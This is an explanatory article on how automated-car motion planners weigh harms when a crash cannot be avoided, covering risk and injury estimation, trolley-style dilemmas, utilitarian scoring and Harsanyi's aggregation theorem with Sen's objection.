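# Moral frameworks and preference-based scoring for automated driving when a crash cannot be avoided

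## How an automated car comes to choose between harms

An automated car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. One part of that software, the motion planner, chooses the car's trajectory, which is its path and its speed at each moment, for the next few seconds. The planner scores possible trajectories with a formula called a cost function, and the car follows the one with the lowest score. Usually the choice matters little because the trajectories differ only in details such as how smooth or quick they are. Occasionally every available trajectory carries a substantial risk of hitting someone, and the same formula then determines who bears that risk. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued for more than a decade about what the formula should contain and whether these situations deserve the attention they get.

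### The planning loop

An automated car first uses cameras, radar and laser scanners to estimate where it is and what surrounds it. Its software then predicts what other road users will do. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner built at the Technical University of Munich that uses a neural network to make these predictions. For each road user, the network outputs a most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of probability around it to allow for error.

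The planner next generates candidate trajectories. Many planners describe the car's position by its distance along the road and its sideways distance from the centreline, so they can treat a curved road as if it were straight. *RACP* (2024), a paper on planning under uncertain predictions, samples a range of end states in both directions. The car might hold its speed, accelerate or give way, and it might keep its lane, change lane or move over slightly. *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) describes how smooth curves turn these end states into trajectories and how the software then checks them. The software compares the car's position at each sampled time, for instance 0.1 seconds ahead, with the predicted position of every obstacle at that time, and discards any trajectory that overlaps with an obstacle. It scores each remaining trajectory by adding up several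 terms, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and chooses the one with the lowest score. The car follows that trajectory for only a fraction of a second before the software repeats the procedure with new sensor data.

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner sorts candidate trajectories into four levels of validity and always picks from the highest level that contains any, so it can still choose one in an emergency when every option is dangerous. While valid trajectories exist, its cost function adds up risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. When there are none, it counts only risk. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to a given person. The planner estimates that harm on a scale from 0 to 1 from factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact.

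### When no trajectory is safe

If a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on a dry road brakes at 8 m/s² without delay, it stops in about 12 m (its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 13.9² / 16). If a person appears 8 m ahead, the car reaches them at √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 8) ≈ 8.1 m/s, or about 29 km/h. A braking delay of a tenth of a second raises that speed to about 34 km/h.

The car may be able to steer around the pedestrian instead of braking. Suppose the tyres can push it sideways at the same 8 m/s². A car 1.8 m wide has to shift about 1.15 m to clear a person half a metre wide who stands in the middle of its path. That takes 0.54 seconds, during which the car covers 7.4 m. In theory, it can just miss the person, but real steering takes some time to take effect, so the margin may vanish. The car will also still be doing nearly 50 km/h, because the tyres' grip was used for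 turning instead of braking. There is no dilemma if the next lane is empty, but if a cyclist is riding there, the swerve moves the danger from the pedestrian to the cyclist and makes the impact faster than if the car had braked.

In a crash-unavoidable situation, every trajectory the car can still drive carries a substantial risk of collision. Robotics uses a stricter concept, the inevitable collision state, in which every future trajectory is certain to end in a collision. The looser definition is more useful on roads because other people's movements can never be predicted with certainty.

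Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, give an example in which another driver causes the danger. An oncoming car suddenly swerves into the automated car's lane, too close for braking to prevent a crash. Staying in the lane means a head-on collision with the driver at fault, and perhaps the worst outcome for the automated car's passenger. Swerving into the opposite lane risks hitting a second oncoming car, whose driver did nothing wrong. Swerving towards the pavement protects the passenger best but puts a pedestrian in great danger.

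### Ways of ranking the outcomes

Moral philosophy offers several ways to rank such options. Utilitarianism, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, holds that the right act has the best total outcome, counting everyone's welfare equally. A utilitarian planner would add up the expected harm to everybody and choose the trajectory with the smallest sum, even if one person bore nearly all of that harm.

Under maximin, the car instead chooses the option whose worst outcome for any person is least bad. The rule's best-known source is John Rawls, who asked what rules people would accept if they did not know what their position in society would be.

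A deontological constraint is a duty or prohibition that holds even when breaking it would reduce total harm. The classic example is Immanuel Kant's, which *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) summarises as a ban on using rational agents as instruments, regardless of the outcome. A constraint on a car might forbid it to mount the pavement and hit a bystander, however many people in the road that would save.

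Preference-based ethics starts from what people want. Preference utilitarianism defines welfare as the satisfaction of people's preferences and adds up that satisfaction across everyone affected. Another approach is to ask people how cars should behave and build the rule from their answers. *The Ethical Decision Head* proposes to train driving software on human preference signals in this way. The two approaches can give different results, because counting answers ignores how much each person has at stake.

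### Trolleys, tunnels and a bus on a bridge

The debate about automated cars took its central example from a 1967 article by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. The driver of a runaway tram can steer onto a track with five men on it or a track with one, and whoever is on the chosen track will die. Foot compared this with the case of a judge who could prevent deadly riots by having an innocent person executed. The same number of lives could be at stake in both cases, yet steering towards the one man seems permissible and the execution does not. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) sets out Foot's explanation, which is that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. The driver will break a duty not to harm on either track and so may choose the lesser harm, whereas the judge would break such a duty in order to help others.

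Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. On Foot's account, the bystander should leave the switch alone, since turning it kills one person in order to help five. Thomson thought it permissible to turn the switch but wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. She called the puzzle of why these cases differ the trolley problem. Most people share both judgements. In one study that Hölzer cites, about 90% accepted turning the switch and about 10% accepted the push. Thomson later gave up the view that turning the switch is permissible, and Hölzer notes that the practical equivalent would be to stop treating redirection of a vehicle as an option.

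A car fits neither role neatly. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* that a planner, unlike a trolley, has no initial setting. The planner computes every trajectory, including the one straight ahead, so it is hard to describe carrying straight on as merely letting something happen.

In June 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar published the tunnel problem, a version of the trolley problem for cars, in *An ethical dilemma* on the robotics site Robohub. You are riding in an automated car towards a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you. Millar was less interested in which choice is right than in who should make it. Millar argued that the passenger faces an end-of-life decision, which medicine leaves to the patient, and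 that a designer who imposes an answer acts paternalistically, just as a doctor would. A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog observed that handing over the controls at the last moment would not solve the problem, because there may be no time to react. The passenger's wishes would have to be in the software beforehand.

The medical analogy is flawed because a patient who refuses treatment risks only their own life, while the passenger's choice also decides what happens to the child. When Robohub put the case to its readers, 64% wanted the car to go straight on and 36% wanted it to swerve. A poll of a robotics site's readers is poor evidence of public opinion, but it did show that neither answer was obvious.

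On the engineering side of the debate, Goodall (2014) argued in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that even a perfectly working automated car will sometimes crash. For example, a car waiting at a red light with traffic on all sides cannot escape a distracted truck driver coming up from behind. A computer will be in control because a human cannot reliably take over with a few seconds' warning. Programmers write the computer's logic months or years before the crash, whereas a human driver decides in the moment. Goodall concluded that this logic has a moral component when injury is unavoidable.

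Goodall's illustration, adapted from the writer Gary Marcus, puts the car on a two-lane bridge as an oncoming bus drifts into its lane. The car can veer off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash for two vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right. If the bus corrects its course, which is unlikely, everyone escapes; if not, the result is a severe two-vehicle crash. A simple way to compare the three is to score each trajectory X by

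f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x, s(x) is the severity of an outcome and P(x | X) its probability if the car takes that trajectory. The probabilities are the hard part technically. The severities are the hard part morally, since they reduce death, injury and damaged property to one scale.

### Do such dilemmas matter?

Many writers think the trolley comparison is misleading. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) criticised it early on, and *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reviews the dispute that followed. In the thought experiment everyone knows who will die, while a car's planning software has only probabilities. The thought experiment also leaves out how the danger arose. On a real road, one person may have caused it by driving recklessly, and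 several philosophers hold that this person should bear more of the risk.

Another objection, common in the car industry, is that such situations are rare. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich calls extreme situations "a distraction" from ordinary ones. According to Nyholm, Himmelreich also doubts that a car going too fast to avoid a crash would have time to make a meaningful choice. This doubt is less convincing, at least for planners like the Munich one, because they already rank their options at every time step and need no special routine for emergencies.

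The case for ordinary situations is stronger. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists about choices such as whether to cross a double yellow line to overtake a cyclist. Another of their examples is whether to slow down when approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view, which protects someone who may not be there but holds up traffic. The dilemma in the earlier calculation arose only because of a similar choice, the speed that the planner had accepted before the person appeared. At 40 km/h, with the same brakes, the car would have stopped in 7.7 m and hit nobody.

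The most technical objection is that the car should just brake. Rebecca Davnall's *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* argues that the best emergency stop is the optimal response in all these hypothetical cases. Tyres have limited grip, and any grip used for steering is unavailable for braking, so a car slows fastest in a straight line. Hölzer also wants braking as the default, and adds that current sensors cannot reliably tell a person's age or even always count the people ahead.

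That argument works best when people stand equally close in every direction. Geisslinger and colleagues object in their 2021 article that it fails when one obstacle is further away than another. Goodall holds that at highway speeds braking combined with a swerve is often more effective than braking alone. The simple figures used above support this, since a car at 100 km/h needs about 48 m to stop but only about 15 m to move 1.15 m sideways. Robinson and colleagues also remark that braking alone is itself a policy and needs a defence. In the tunnel case, a car following that policy would hit the child.

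An expert group of the European Commission treated dilemmas as an extreme case of the risk management that planners do all the time. When a car passes between a cyclist on its right and an oncoming lorry on its left, moving half a metre to the left gives the cyclist more room but brings the passenger closer to the lorry. Nobody is likely to be hurt, but any position in the lane divides the risk between the cyclist and the passenger.

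Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, compared two planners in 683 simulated scenes of turning, merging and highway driving. One minimised only the automated car's own risk, and the other gave equal weight to the car's risk and the risk to others. The second planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages may not hold on real streets, because the other vehicles in the simulations could not react and the researchers set by hand how well others could predict the car. The results still show that ordinary planning redistributes risk among road users, and that the cost function affects who bears it.

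The trolley problem is not a realistic model of driving, and its more careful defenders do not say it is. Geoff Keeling, whose defence Nyholm summarises, compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which is useful even though it describes no actual gas exactly. A stark case can help people work out whether they care more about the total harm or about the worst-off person, but it does not show an engineer how to compare a small chance of a death with a large chance of a broken leg. A planner has to make comparisons of that sort many times a minute.

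## Estimating who would be hurt, and how badly

To compare a small chance of a death with a large chance of a broken leg, a planner must estimate, for each person on each trajectory, the probability that the car hits them and the harm if it does. Every moral framework relies on such estimates. Even a flat ban on endangering bystanders requires software that can detect when a bystander is in danger.

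### From predicted positions to a probability

Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes how the Munich planner calculates the probability. Its prediction network takes in up to two seconds of a road user's past positions, the past positions of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, the network outputs an expected position and a covariance matrix, which holds the likely size of the error in each direction and the correlation between the two errors. Together these define a two-dimensional bell curve over the road, PDF(X, Y). The collision probability at a given moment is roughly the share of that curve that lies under the automated car:

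p ≈ ∫∫ PDF(X, Y) dx dy,

where the integral runs over the rectangle that the car would occupy. Other vehicles are not points, so the planner builds the curve from three parts, one each for the vehicle's middle, front and rear.

This example considers only the sideways direction. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is about to pass a pedestrian 0.5 m wide, and the network predicts that the pedestrian will be 1.5 m from the car's centreline. The gap between them would be 0.35 m. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the chance of a collision is about 24%. If the standard deviation is 0.25 m, the chance is about 8%, although the car's path and the pedestrian's predicted position are the same.

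The planner has to repeat this calculation for every trajectory, road user and time step, ten times a second, so researchers look for shortcuts. Some draw a single circle around each road user, which is fast but inaccurate for something as long as a car. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) instead cover each vehicle with several overlapping circles. The circles enclose the whole vehicle, so the method tends to overestimate the probability of a collision. With three circles per vehicle, one estimate took 0.43 milliseconds on a laptop. That is fast enough for a planner that refines a single trajectory, but one that samples 100 trajectories and checks each against five road users at 20 time steps would need 10,000 estimates, or more than four seconds if it ran them one after another.

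To save time, Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, first check whether the outlines of two road users would overlap if both followed their most likely paths, and calculate a probability only if they would. Unless the outlines include a safety margin, this check would skip the pedestrian in the example above, who has a 24% chance of being in the car's way.

### From impact to injury

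The usual measure of how violent a crash is for one of the parties is Δv ("delta-v"), the change in that party's velocity during the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues calculate it for a road user A who collides with a road user B as

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

Here m_A and m_B are the two masses, v_A and v_B are the speeds just before impact, and α is the angle between the directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other. It equals the difference of the two speeds if both travel the same way (α = 0°) and their sum if they meet head-on (α = 180°). The fraction in front follows from conservation of momentum, assuming the two move on together after the impact, and is larger for the lighter party.

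When a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the pedestrian's velocity changes by 1,500 / 1,575 × 10 ≈ 9.5 m/s. The car's velocity changes by 75 / 1,575 × 10 ≈ 0.5 m/s, which the people inside feel as a jolt. If the car hits a solid wall instead, m_B is effectively infinite, the fraction becomes 1, and the occupants undergo the full 10 m/s change in velocity.

The angle is an important part of the formula. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of danger measures, lists a version without the angle that uses only the masses and the difference between the speeds. For two cars of equal mass that meet head-on at 15 m/s each, that version gives a Δv of zero, but the Munich formula gives 15 m/s.

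The next step turns Δv into a probability of injury. Doctors grade injuries on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS), which *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) describes as running from 1 for minor to 5 for life-threatening. MAIS3+ means an injury of level 3 or above, which counts as serious. Geisslinger and colleagues took crash records from the Crash Report Sampling System of the US road safety agency, NHTSA, and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that always lies between 0 and 1:

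H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

H is the harm, e is the constant 2.718…, and the three coefficients come from the data. c₀ determines how low the curve starts, c₁ determines how fast harm rises with Δv, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that is hit. H reaches 0.5 where Δv equals (c₀ − c_area) / c₁. The researchers fitted separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer more harm at the same Δv. The pedestrian in the worked case is therefore worse off, with twenty times the Δv and no car body for protection.

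Harm on this scale is the probability of a serious injury if the collision happens. Multiplying it by the collision probability gives the overall probability that the person is seriously hurt, which makes the planner's risk values easy to interpret.

The curve wrongly stays slightly above zero even when Δv is zero. People in a car that hits a pedestrian have a Δv of only about 0.5 m/s, where the curve is close to its minimum, so the small harm that the planner assigns to them may come more from the shape of the curve than from the crash records. Geisslinger does not expect the error at zero to matter, because two objects at a standstill do not collide, but that reasoning does not cover collisions with a low Δv.

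*Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), on braking aided by radio messages between vehicles, fits logistic curves to data from GIDAS, a German crash database. It uses impact speed instead of Δv and has separate curves for the braking car, an opposing car and a bicycle. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* also gives a rule by Joksch for the probability of a death in a two-vehicle crash, P ≈ (Δv / 31.74)⁴, with Δv in metres per second. Under this rule, doubling Δv multiplies the probability by 16, from about 0.3% at 7.5 m/s to about 5% at 15 m/s.

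In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf and colleagues multiply kinetic energy by a weight that depends on which parts of the vehicles collide. In their demonstration the weight is 20 where the front of one vehicle strikes the middle of the other, 5 for front against front and 1 for everything else. They chose these weights by hand, so the results show that the method can score a hit on the driver's door differently from one near the rear, but not how much worse the hit on the door is. The masses also enter the formula symmetrically, so any difference between the harm to a car's driver and the harm to a pedestrian would have to come from the weights.

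In their comparison of planners, Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner treats risk as the same for both parties to a collision. They are wrong about injury, as the 9.5 m/s and 0.5 m/s in the worked case show. They are right about collision probability, because the planner estimates how uncertain other people's movements are but not how uncertain the car's movements look to them, for instance to a driver who has the car in a blind spot.

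### Moral choices inside the estimate

If MAIS3+ is the measure, a serious fracture and a death count the same, and a minor injury does not count. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking death against lifelong disability. In their 2021 article, they argue that nobody knows how to weigh the two, and that crash prediction is too coarse to tell them apart. The point about prediction seems too strong, since Joksch's rule and the US injury curves do estimate deaths separately, if roughly. A common category also doesn't avoid the moral question, because it treats one death as equal to one serious injury.

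*EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety metric for the perception software of automated cars, uses a scale that does rank them. If death is more likely than not, the severity is between 0.8 and 1. If death is less likely than that but a serious injury is more likely than not, it is between 0.2 and 0.8. If only an injury of level 2 or above is likely, it is at most 0.2. A crash with a 40% chance of serious injury has a harm of 0.4 on the Munich scale and at most 0.2 on this one. At 70%, the figures are 0.7 and 0.44, provided death is still less likely than not. Better crash data could not show which scale is right, because the scales differ in how bad they rate the outcomes.

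The Munich model also leaves out property damage. Goodall's severity scale included it, but Geisslinger and colleagues hold that personal injury must clearly come first. The model therefore scores a trajectory that would wreck a row of parked cars only by its danger to people.

Age and sex are left out too, in line with ethics committees and the law in many countries. The usual worry is that software might value a young person's life above an old person's. But age also affects how easily a person is injured. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) names the pedestrian's age, the vehicle's size and the impact speed as the main influences on injury, but models only speed. If a frail pedestrian and a robust one receive the same harm value, the planner understates the danger to the frail one. The planner does account for the vulnerability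 of people who have no car body to protect them. One practical reason to include that but not age is that sensors cannot reliably judge age.

Finally, the planner has to reduce a danger that changes from moment to moment to one number per person. Geisslinger and colleagues use the peak:

R(u) = max over t of p(u, t) · H(u, t),

where u is the trajectory and t is time. Their reason is that the dangers at successive moments are not independent. A pedestrian who is half a metre from the predicted position now will probably still be off it a tenth of a second later, so adding up the moments would count much of the same danger again. Tolksdorf and colleagues nevertheless add them up in their comparison of planners, with a discount for later moments.

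Suppose one trajectory keeps the car close to a cyclist for two seconds, at a risk of 0.01 in each of 20 time steps, while another has a single moment of risk at 0.02. The long pass scores better under the peak rule, at 0.01 against 0.02, but ten times worse under a plain sum, at 0.20 against 0.02. Its true risk lies between 0.01 and 0.20, depending on how strongly the errors at successive moments are correlated. The peak rule therefore understates the risk from a car that stays close to someone for a long time, as cyclists often experience.

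### Where the estimates go wrong

In a 2021 article, Geisslinger and colleagues list many reasons why a collision probability is uncertain. Sensors are noisy and have limited range, parked vehicles hide people, and software may misjudge what or where an object is. The Munich planner models only the uncertainty in predicting where other road users will go, so a child behind a parked van adds nothing to its risk estimate until the sensors detect the child.

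Geisslinger points out that the predicted bell curves spread beyond the road into places where a vehicle could not be. The probability left on the road adds up to less than 1, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same prediction network in their simulations and found that its predictions were often physically impossible and too confident, especially for the first moments. They replaced predictions that exceeded an acceleration limit with the assumption that the road user would keep the same speed and rate of turn. When a crash cannot be avoided, there may be no time beyond those first moments. A prediction that is too confident can make a close pass look much safer than it is, as with the pedestrian 35 cm from the car.

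Li and Okhrin's prediction network covers vehicles only. For pedestrians and cyclists, they take the path each person later followed in the recorded data and add random noise. A car on the road cannot know that path in advance, so their results probably overstate how well the method would protect pedestrians and cyclists.

Crash records introduce a different kind of error. In the US data, a side impact looks worse on the driver's side than on the passenger's side because every moving car has a driver and many have no passenger. Without a correction, the planner would favour hitting other cars on the passenger side. The Munich researchers removed the bias by making the curve symmetrical. They could spot it because there is no physical reason for the difference, but other biases may be less obvious.

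Some types of crash are also too rare for researchers to fit injury curves well. The researchers who used the German database merged one impact zone with another because it had too few cases. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control* reports that, above a Δv of 85 km/h, a US curve for injuries of any level fits poorly with the curves for more severe injuries. The curves should be consistent, because every severe injury also counts as an injury of any level.

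Estimates also need to account for severe injuries at low speeds. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels* cites a US study in which 31.7% of severe injuries happened at impact speeds below 32 km/h, and a British one in which 32.7% happened below 30 km/h. These figures are shares of all severe injuries, not the chance of a severe injury at those speeds. According to the same paper, American and British vehicles are likely to differ in size and safety equipment, so an injury-risk curve fitted in one country may not suit another.

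Even with perfect curves, the planner would lack data on much of what determines an injury, including how many people are in another car, where they sit, whether they wear seat belts and whether the car has airbags. It can only estimate the car's mass from its type. It gives a car with five people inside the same harm value as a car with only a driver, which is a serious gap for a rule that counts people.

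### An example of three trajectories

In this invented example, an automated car with one occupant is driving along a road when a pedestrian steps into its lane, too close for the car to stop. A cyclist is riding in the next lane, and a barrier is on the other side. The car can brake in its lane (A), brake and swerve towards the cyclist (B), or brake and swerve into the barrier (C). For each person, the table gives the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to them.

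| | A: brake in lane | B: brake and swerve towards the cyclist | C: brake and swerve into the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 | 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 | 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.180 | 0 |
| Occupant | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 1.0 × 0.22 = 0.220 |
| Total risk | 0.324 | 0.210 | 0.235 |

The physics of the worked case explains the numbers. In A, the occupant is as likely to be in a collision as the pedestrian but hardly feels it, because the car is so much heavier. In C, the barrier does not give way, so the occupant undergoes the car's whole change in velocity, though protected by a seat belt and the car body. The car would hit the cyclist in B harder than the pedestrian in A because it loses less speed when it swerves. If harm is the probability of a serious injury, the totals are expected numbers of seriously injured people.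 In 1,000 repetitions of the situation, A would seriously injure about 324 people, B about 210 and C about 235.

Small changes in the estimates would reverse the order of B and C. If the chance of hitting the cyclist were 0.35 instead of 0.30, B's total would rise to about 0.243 and exceed C's. If the harm to the occupant at the barrier were 0.19 instead of 0.22, C's total would fall to 0.205, below B's. An overconfident prediction or a wrong assumption about a seat belt could easily cause an error of that size. A's poor result is less sensitive to such errors, since the pedestrian's harm would have to fall from 0.35 to about 0.25 before A did as well as C.

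## Minimising total harm: the utilitarian rule

A utilitarian planner chooses between A, B and C by the bottom row of the table, taking the trajectory u with the smallest total risk:

J(u) = Σ R_i(u),

where R_i(u) is the risk to person i. B wins with 0.210, against 0.235 for C and 0.324 for A. The cyclist, who had nothing to do with the emergency, bears 0.180 of that 0.210, or about 86%. The pedestrian who stepped into the road bears 0.015.

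The Munich planner uses this rule, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle, as one of several terms. They divide the sum by the number of road users. That number is the same for every trajectory within a scene, so the division does not change how the rule ranks them. It matters only when the planner combines the sum with other terms.

The rule counts the occupant as one person among everyone at risk, so it does not require self-sacrifice. Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three planners, including an even-handed one that in effect minimises the sum of all risks and a selfless one that counts only the risk to others. The selfless planner produced the highest total risk of the three. It put the automated car in much more danger than the even-handed planner did, and reduced the risk to everyone else only slightly more.

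### Deaths, welfare and preferences

"Minimising harm" can mean several things. Suppose a car must choose between a 2% chance of killing a pedestrian and a 60% chance of breaking a cyclist's leg. A rule that minimises deaths endangers the cyclist, however small the pedestrian's risk. A rule that maximises welfare requires a judgement of how much worse it is to die than to break a leg. It endangers the cyclist if death is more than 30 times as bad (0.60 / 0.02), and the pedestrian if it is less. A rule that satisfies preferences depends on how strongly each person wants to avoid the injury they risk, and a dancer may dread a broken leg more than an office worker. Under the Munich harm scale, which treats a serious fracture and a death alike, the car would compare 0.60 with 0.02 and endanger the pedestrian.

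Maximising welfare, unlike counting deaths, also gives a reason to consider age, because a 20-year-old who dies usually loses more years of life than an 80-year-old. The Munich researchers deliberately left age out.

*Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) divides utilitarianism into three claims. Welfarism is the claim that only people's welfare makes a state of affairs good or bad. Sum-ranking adds that welfare up across people, and consequentialism judges actions by the states of affairs they lead to. A planner that minimises expected serious injuries follows sum-ranking and consequentialism but only approximates welfarism, because it counts injuries and has no other information about people's welfare.

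### Preference utilitarianism

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer are the best-known defenders of the view that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. In an essay that Sen and Williams reprint, Harsanyi asks how a person can judge two societies morally and not just from self-interest. The answer is to choose between them as if one had an equal chance of occupying each position in either society. With n positions, a rational chooser then maximises

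(U₁ + U₂ + … + U_n) / n,

the average utility of everyone concerned. In the car example, someone with an equal chance of being the pedestrian, the cyclist or the occupant would face a risk of 0.108 under A, 0.070 under B and 0.078 under C, and would choose B.

Hare instead asks what a person could prescribe for everyone, including for cases in which that person is the victim. He holds that cheating people harms them even if they never find out, because they very much want not to be cheated. A theory based on pleasure and pain has trouble explaining that harm. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer asks the decision-maker to give equal weight to the similar interests of everyone affected, and he understands interests largely as preferences. He later moved to a version of utilitarianism based on happiness.

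Some preferences are a poor guide to welfare. For example, someone may want to cross a road only because they have not seen the lorry. Harsanyi therefore counted informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, a response to Harsanyi, argues that the same reasoning supports counting happiness instead, since many people also want others to do well and a sum of preferences would count those others more than once. In a crash, such a sum would give a child with twenty anxious relatives more weight than a stranger with none.

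Preferences can also adapt to bad conditions. Sen and Williams give the example of a person under a severely oppressive regime who lacks the courage to desire freedom. Cyclists who have grown used to cars passing too close may hardly mind it, and a planner that relied on their preferences would give them less room.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The equal-chance argument leads to a sum because it assumes that the moral point of view is that of a chooser who does not know their position. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 also reaches a sum, but without that assumption. It uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a scale built from a person's choices between gambles. Suppose that death has a utility of 0 and escaping unhurt has a utility of 1. If someone is indifferent between breaking a leg for certain and a gamble with a 95% chance of escaping unhurt and a 5% chance of death, the broken leg has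 a utility of 0.95 for that person.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three assumptions:

- Each person's ranking of the options, including risky ones, obeys expected utility theory, so the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
- The ranking of options as better or worse overall obeys the same theory.
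- If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

The sum follows in a few steps. By the Pareto condition, two options that give each person the same expected utility are equally good overall. Overall value W therefore depends only on the individual utilities U₁ to U_n. Now toss a fair coin between any two options. Each person's expected utility is halfway between the values of those options, and by the second assumption W must be halfway too. The same holds for a coin with any other bias. The only functions that always behave in this way are linear ones, so

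W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + a_nU_n + c,

where c is a constant. The weights a₁ to a_n are positive because an improvement for one person that costs nobody else anything must raise W.

This is a strong conclusion from modest premises, as a case with two pedestrians shows. Each has a 50% chance of injury. In one version exactly one of them will be hurt, and in the other either both will be or neither will. Neither pedestrian has a reason to prefer one version, so the theorem implies that the two are equally good overall. Anyone who thinks it is worse for one person to suffer while the other escapes has to reject one of the assumptions. As Greaves notes, people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition when it is applied to risks.

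The argument still holds approximately when that condition fails slightly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if the condition fails by at most a given amount, overall value is within half that amount of a weighted sum.

Disagreement about probabilities is a more serious problem. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities, and fails if people use their own. A passenger who trusts the brakes and a pedestrian who does not may rank the same trajectories differently, although both only want to avoid injury. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner sums risks that depend on what each road user can predict about the others, so the theorem cannot justify adding them.

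### Why the weights stay open

The theorem does not determine the weights, because a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility scale has no natural unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying the cyclist's utilities by ten and dividing the cyclist's weight by ten leaves the ranking of options unchanged. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) also notes that the theorem can guarantee equal weights only if the size of each person's utility numbers already has a meaning.

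In the car example, the result depends on the weights. If the cyclist's risk counts 14% more than the other risks, B's total rises to about 0.235, the same as C's. With any higher weight, C has the lower total and the car hits the barrier.

Further axioms can fix the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) starts from Harsanyi's theorem and adds axioms that lead to relative utilitarianism. This rule rescales each person's utility from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, then sums the rescaled utilities with equal weight. The result depends heavily on which outcomes are included in the rescaling. If only the possible outcomes of one emergency were included, and the worst the occupant faced was a jolt, that jolt would count as much as the pedestrian's death.

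Planners that add up risks with equal weights therefore assume that a serious injury is equally bad for everyone, which the theorem does not establish. The assumption is reasonable for a car that knows nothing about the people in front of it, and many people would want it even if the car knew more. But it is justified by equality between persons, which requires a separate argument, such as Harsanyi's equal-chance argument.

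### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that the result was utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, while the theorem adds up numbers derived from choices between gambles, and Sen saw no reason to think that the two were the same. John Weymark later developed the objection.

Suppose well-being runs from 0 to 100 and a cautious person's utility is the square root of their well-being. This person is indifferent between a certain 25 (utility 5) and an even chance of 100 or 0 (average utility 5). The utilities of two such people add up to 10 whether both have 25 or one has 100 and the other 0. Harsanyi's sum therefore ranks the two situations as equal, although total well-being is 50 in the first and 100 in the second. On Sen's view, the sum gives extra weight to the worse-off person, which a utilitarian would not do.

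Harsanyi replied that Sen's proposal was a "camouflage operation". If society should choose whatever maximises a weighted sum of these utilities, he saw nothing to gain from refusing to call them measures of welfare. That does not really answer Sen's question of whether the utilities measure how well people's lives go.

Greaves offers a better defence. The example above assumes a scale on which 100 is four times as much well-being as 25, independently of what people would choose. Greaves doubts that earlier utilitarians had such a scale. They could rank lives, but "well-being" had no precise meaning when they compared the sizes of the differences between them. Harsanyi was therefore entitled to use gambles to give it one, and the dispute is about the meaning of a word. Sen thought that people could judge such differences by introspection, and anyone who agrees will still find the objection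 convincing. Greaves concedes a separate criticism, that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism.

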